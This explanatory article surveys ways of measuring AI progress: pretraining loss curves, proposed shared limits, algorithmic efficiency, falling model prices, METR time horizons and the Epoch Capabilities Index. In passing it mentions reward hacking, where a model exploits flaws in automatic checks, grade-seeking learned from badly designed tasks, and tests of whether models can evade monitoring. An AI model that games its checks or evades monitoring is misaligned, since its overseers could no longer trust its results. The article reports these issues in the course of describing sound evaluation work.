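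There is good evidence for the pause. According to thezvi, the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI predicted at the time that training compute could start growing again once companies had more chips.

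If OpenAI was catching up, the sevenfold figure compares an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one, and an average over both is a better guide to the long run. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half. At the rate since February 2026, it would take less than five months. If the recent gains came from a backlog of research, they should slow once it is used up, so OpenAI's next few models should show which rate is closer.

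### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to predict, so the loss rises even if the model is just as good. A text with a total loss of 900 has an average loss of 0.90 if it is cut into 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 if it is cut into 950. The switch could have distorted the comparison between GPT-4 and later models, but it happened in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

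Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, expects that companies may need this measure to compare models with different tokenizers. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because they use the same tokenizer, and it found MAI-2 Base roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

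The held-out set is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. One point in favor of Ord's explanation is that every model predicts the same code, so an oddity in the sample will tend to affect them all.

A more important limitation is that the test consists only of code. Developers choose how much code to include in the training data, and adding more could lower this loss without making the model better at anything else. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the text they learned from. It used its own codebase because it relies most on these numbers to judge its progress.

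The largest gap in the record is everything after pretraining. This gap was Anthropic's main objection to OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI development.

### The proposal for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes beyond it. For example, they might need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, but the proposal doesn't yet give a number for the first. It also calls for shared standards for testing models in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 by the time developers first use them.

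A limit on pretraining loss, unlike a limit on training compute, accounts for improvements in efficiency, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to IT之家. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of the three, at 0.876, but scores only 137, so a minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

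Such a limit could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to seek high grades in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. OpenAI had already proposed other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

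Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Finding a common limit would also be difficult in practice because it would require a shared test that no company had trained on.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

A falling loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute, so Raschka would like to see OpenAI's points plotted against training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of a better training recipe, researchers train models of several sizes with an old recipe and a new one, then fit a scaling curve to each set of results. The curves show how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the new one needs 10²³, the new one is three times as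 efficient.

In the most widely used estimate, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 3× a year, halving every 7.6 months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites this figure but suggests that recent progress on loss alone had been somewhat slower, partly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and to data that improves performance on useful tasks more than it reduces loss.

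To find out where the gains came from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Losses can't be compared fairly across different training data, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of 44×, or only about 1.9× a year.

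Other small-scale evidence shows much faster gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33× speedup. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short token sequences retrieved from text. The total speedup is about 400× in under two and a half years. But some of it came from faster software, such as new versions of the programming library PyTorch, and volunteers spent hundreds of hours tuning a single tiny training run.

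Among larger models, the coding company Magic reports a large gain. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that, by Magic's account, matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, so memorization is a less likely explanation. The advantage over DeepSeek's model ranged from 21× on mathematics papers to 127× on written solutions to mathematics problems, so no single figure describes the efficiency gain across subjects. Magic also deliberately gives some subjects, such as local news, low priority.

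Magic's result compares two companies at one date, so it doesn't give a yearly rate, but it suggests that companies differ enough in efficiency that a study of public models could misjudge the frontier. Anthropic's disclosures also suggest this. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models each took less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, released in 2025.

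### How far the gains depend on scale

These estimates disagree partly because an improvement can save a larger fraction of compute at some model sizes than at others. A new recipe that changes only the constant a in the scaling law saves the same fraction at every size, but if it also changes b, the fraction depends on size. Suppose a new recipe raises b from 0.05 to 0.055 and is as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP it will be four times as efficient as the old one, but an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have shown no improvement.

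Patel and Han think their result understates the value of better model design. Many design innovations make it possible to train large models by preventing breakdowns during training or saving memory. An experiment with 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3 used, can't detect that benefit. They also suspect that the result overstates the value of better data. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost all of it, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the large model would have to train on it dozens of times.

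Magic, however, found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, so speedrun records can fall faster than efficiency improves at the frontier. The estimate of 3× a year is a reasonable middle figure, but 2× or 5× would not be surprising.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

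where efficiency is measured relative to some earlier date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, three years after GPT-4. That is five times GPT-4's physical compute. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the developer gets 27 times as much out of each operation, so the model has 135 times GPT-4's effective compute. A developer using the methods of 2023 would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, more than five times the largest known training run. If efficiency improved only 1.9× a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the model would have about 34 times GPT-4's effective compute.

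Growth rates multiply in the same way. If physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and doubles about every three months. If growth in physical compute slowed to 2.5× a year, effective compute would still grow 7.5× a year, as long as efficiency kept improving at the same pace. It might not, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

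Effective compute also helps in judging the bend in OpenAI's loss curve. Under the scaling law, loss falls at a rate proportional to the logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, that factor has to be raised to the power of 7.1, whatever the values of b and E. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 3× a year, its growth would have had to rise to more than 2,000× a year. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, 18× would be enough. A company could manage 18× for a short time by combining a much larger training run with two years of unused research. The years before the bend were therefore probably unusually slow, as gw argues.

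### The falling price of a given score

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. Rates vary widely around that average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

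Earlier estimates vary just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price per token at a given level of performance may be falling 10× to 1,000× a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study of the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. That cost fell 24.5× a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23× a year on the harder AIME 2024.

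Cheaper hardware explains a small part of the 13-fold fall. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, which leaves a factor of 8.7 to explain.

Smaller models probably account for much of the rest. A model with a tenth of the parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run. If training becomes 3× as efficient each year, and developers divide the saving evenly between fewer parameters and less training text, the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Developers can shrink a model further by training it on much more text than the amount that would minimize training costs. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are overtrained in this way by a factor of up to 100.

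The best evidence that smaller models matter comes from those that people can download and run themselves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. Their users pay for the card and the electricity, so these savings don't depend on what AI companies charge.

Together, better chips and the 1.7× reduction in parameters make a given score about 2.6× cheaper each year. The remaining factor of 5 has to come from overtraining, faster software, designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token, shorter answers and lower profit margins. Companies don't publish enough about their costs for outsiders to separate these causes. Better methods can keep lowering prices for as long as the methods improve, but companies can't cut their margins indefinitely.

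If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it would cost $77 a year later and about $6 the year after that. An ability that is too expensive for ordinary use when it first appears could therefore become affordable within a year or two, even if the most capable models stopped improving.

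## Tests that time tasks against human experts

METR measures how much work a model can finish on its own, which pretraining loss and prices do not show. Its metric is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a human expert.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

Most of METR's published figures are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR wrote 66 of the short tasks for its time-horizon tests. Another 157 come from HCAST, its larger collection of software tasks, and five are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. A typical task is to write a function or train a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with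 written instructions and an automatic check of the result.

METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempt a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

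Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks, then has the model attempt each test task six to eight times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic check instead of doing the task. They also make sure the model had enough tokens to finish.

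METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate plotted against the logarithm of human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A task that belongs to a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate. Solving for t gives the length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

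t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, t equals h. At 80%, it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes and its 50% time horizon is two hours. The left side of the first formula is 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for the three task lengths. Each fourfold increase in task length lowers it by 1.39, which is ln 4, so β is 1. Another model might have the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, with a β of 0.6. It would succeed at 30% of eight-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

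Real models can have curves that flat. METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 were time horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These results imply a β of about 0.6.

### Results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported results from 170 tasks, with task length measured by how long human experts take. The length of tasks that AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching almost an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models at the time.

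METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The estimates for recent models also became more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

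| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
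| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | at the edge of METR's reliable range |

The first five rows predate a correction that METR made on March 3, 2026. Its software had penalized steep curves, so all the fitted curves were too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so most of its data comes from tasks shorter than its time horizon, and a flatter curve through that data falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

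The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the set includes tasks the model fails. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. David Rein, a METR researcher, warned at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

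In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives the model's time horizon as roughly 16 hours. At 80% success, the horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR added no later models to that version of the chart, so it covers none of the models that lead the field in late 2026.

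### Longer and less tidy tasks

Other tests already showed that models could finish some much longer tasks. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. Agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program, according to METR's research page. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the limit of Time Horizon 1.1.

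This result shows that length alone no longer prevents AI from completing a software task, but it doesn't establish a time horizon of several weeks. Rebuilding a program suits AI unusually well because the original defines what the new version should do. An agent can repeatedly compare the two and fix differences, and it rarely has to decide what would be worth building. AI companies may also train their models on similar tasks.

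METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, to include much longer tasks than the old set and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment than on coding.

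In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than actual usefulness. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

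Researchers can't yet calculate a doubling time from ratings like these, because the ratings have no natural unit and depend on a few people's judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread through society gradually, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

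### What a time horizon means

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go, according to METR. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem.

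A model's 50% success rate on tasks as long as its time horizon is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

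The human times come from people who had never seen the task before. Most professionals know their own projects well and would do equivalent work faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, a model with a 10-hour time horizon could be expected to succeed half the time at work that takes such an expert one hour.

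Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. In July 2025, METR studied nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons in most of these fields were growing at about the same rate as in software, but from different levels. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model's time horizon on software tasks therefore can't be used to estimate what share of a job it could do.

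Even within software, AI work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half of them. Work inside AI companies is harder still for models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

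Critics disagree with METR about how much these limits matter. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin also considers the group of human experts too small and too closely connected to METR. METR's results from other fields weaken the strongest version of this argument, because they show that the growth isn't limited to one set of software tasks. But those benchmarks also consist largely of well-defined problems, so they don't measure how fast models are improving at messier work.

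In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objects to the 50% threshold, arguing that the models' main problem is reliability and that a test that accepts failure half the time doesn't address it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon accurately. The similar trends mean that reliability is improving too, but a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% is still not reliable at 16-hour tasks. For unsupervised work, the 4-hour horizon at 80% is more relevant.

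### Errors in the human times and in the curve

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. In a March 2026 study for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much such weaknesses matter. By comparing several people's times on the same task, Barry found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.65. For estimates, the corresponding factor is 4.

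Such errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. A model that succeeds at these tasks then gets credit for too many hours. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, seeing how the time horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on extending a trend beyond the data.

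The table shows how several reasonable changes would affect the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to them.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Give all models' curves the same steepness | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
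| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out published tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, more successes on easy tasks would lower a model's time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Giving all the curves the same steepness reduces this problem. Of the methods Barry tried, it was also the best at predicting models' results on task families left out of the fit.

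The drop from removing the published tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On one of its problems, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. Barry therefore thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

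All these results fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, nearly all in its lower part. For Opus 4.6, about 5 to 9 hours seems more likely than 12.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and growth would have been faster than the chart shows.

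### Why the trend became faster

Growth did speed up, with doubling times well below seven months even on cautious assumptions. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, an 18-fold increase and an average doubling time of 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon was only 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest value in the table above, the average doubling time is 4.7 months. The same adjustments would make little difference to o1, because they mainly affect models near the top of the test's range. Without Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 3.8 months, based on GPT-5.2, which had reached about 6 hours two months earlier.

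The choice of tasks can still affect the measured growth rate. With METR's original set, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months. With Time Horizon 1.1, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 for the same two models, or a doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

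The tests also have too few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised a model's time horizon considerably by training it on such contests, without making it much better at other software work. The larger set of tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

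Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution when they reanalyzed the results of 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

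Models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40. Some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 therefore reflects the task-length scale rather than improvement in the models. The scale doesn't explain the growth after o1, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the remaining acceleration. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and the doubling time is shortest in the fit that starts that year. Reinforcement learning also suits METR's tasks, because a program can check every answer. Marcus gives more credit to the tools around the models, such as programs that run code and verify results. Pretraining has also contributed, at least in 2026, when OpenAI's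 loss began to fall faster.

If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the faster trend could be temporary. Developers initially used very little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose from 1% to 50% over two years while the total grew 5× a year, the compute used for it would grow 1,250-fold, or about 35× a year. Once the share stopped rising, that compute could grow only as fast as the total, at 5× a year. Time horizons should then grow more slowly too, unless developers found ways to get more out of each operation.

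METR's November update shows no clear sign that exponential growth is ending on tasks a program can check. The weaker results on judgment fit the view that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress, because it is difficult to apply where success is slow or hard to confirm. Faster growth on METR's older tasks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models will get better at choosing what to research or deciding whether an argument is sound.

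### The cost of running the models

Rising running costs could also explain part of the trend. A time horizon depends on whether a model succeeds, regardless of what the attempt costs. METR tries to give each model enough tokens to finish, so a newer model might do better partly because it uses more tokens on each task.

The cost of using a model matters relative to a person's wages. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average, assuming that checking the result is free. A person earning $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour task, so a model that succeeds half the time is cheaper if each attempt costs less than $600.

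Whether that advantage lasts on longer tasks depends on how fast the model's costs grow. If an attempt at a one-hour task costs $5 and the cost doubles whenever the task length doubles, a model with a 50% success rate stays 15 times cheaper than the person. But if the cost quadruples whenever the length doubles, the advantage halves with each doubling and disappears at 15 hours. A model could then reach a 30-hour time horizon and still cost more than the person on 30-hour tasks.

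In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for such costs, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It calculated from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

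Six AI models then worked on the same problem, each with up to $10,000 per run for computation and running costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up under careful checking. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The maintainer of the speedrun thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

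These are low figures for models that can do tasks lasting hours. Even $3,300 would pay for only 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. But the test was hard, because the models started from the 78th record, after volunteers had found most of the easy improvements. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

The experiment counts against the idea that higher spending explains the whole trend. All six models had the same spending limit, but the newer ones achieved gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could not, so spending more apparently helps only if the model is good enough to use the money.

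High running costs also tend not to last. Suppose the model costs $5,000 per attempt at the eight-hour task, more than eight times as much as the person. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the model will be about a third cheaper than the person a year later.

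## Scores that combine many benchmarks

METR's tasks had become too easy for the best model about 14 months after METR published its first time horizons. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. That is usually too short a period for a single benchmark to show whether models are improving faster in 2026 than they were in 2023.

A test loses precision well before models get every answer right. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A result of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the first range spans about six weeks of progress and the second about seven months. These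 estimates are rough because the post's simple model assumes equal noise at every score, which is wrong near 0% and 100%.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from item response theory, which was built for comparing students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

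1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%. Solving the formula for C gives 130 + ln(0.88/0.12)/0.2, or about 140. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 27%, which gives 150 + ln(0.27/0.73)/0.2, or about 145. Model B has the higher C, although its percentage is far lower and the two models have no benchmark in common. The comparison works only if other models have taken both benchmarks, because their results show how much harder one is than the other.

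The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning programs, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range.

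Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, without using release dates or training compute. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. The index can still be too high for a model trained specifically to do well on a benchmark.

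Álvarez and Barry (2026) introduced the current way of fitting the index in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. This method gives better-justified margins of error, but it can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 23. Tim H (2026) criticized the index for depending on the choice of 99.9% in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

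### Scores and the trend since 2023

The table gives scores that Epoch AI calculated on September 1, 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
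| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The four newest models are within 1.4 points of one another, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so their order means little. Two weeks later, Barry and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol had moved to 162, since each new batch of results can shift the scores of older models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall leader can therefore depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. By November, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2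 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two models were at the top.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The line for models without reasoning rises about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises about 14. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the rate of models without reasoning.

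The reasoning line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches 165.8 in mid-September, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score, and 168.8 in early December. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a record-setting model released in early December.

The top score on the public index rose by about 11 points a year from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro and 17 a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. This isn't clear evidence of a second speed-up in 2026, because the two rates would be equal if Gemini 3 Pro's true score were at the top of its uncertainty interval. Anthropic's AECI, by contrast, grew about 1.9 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it.

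### Testing for a speed-up

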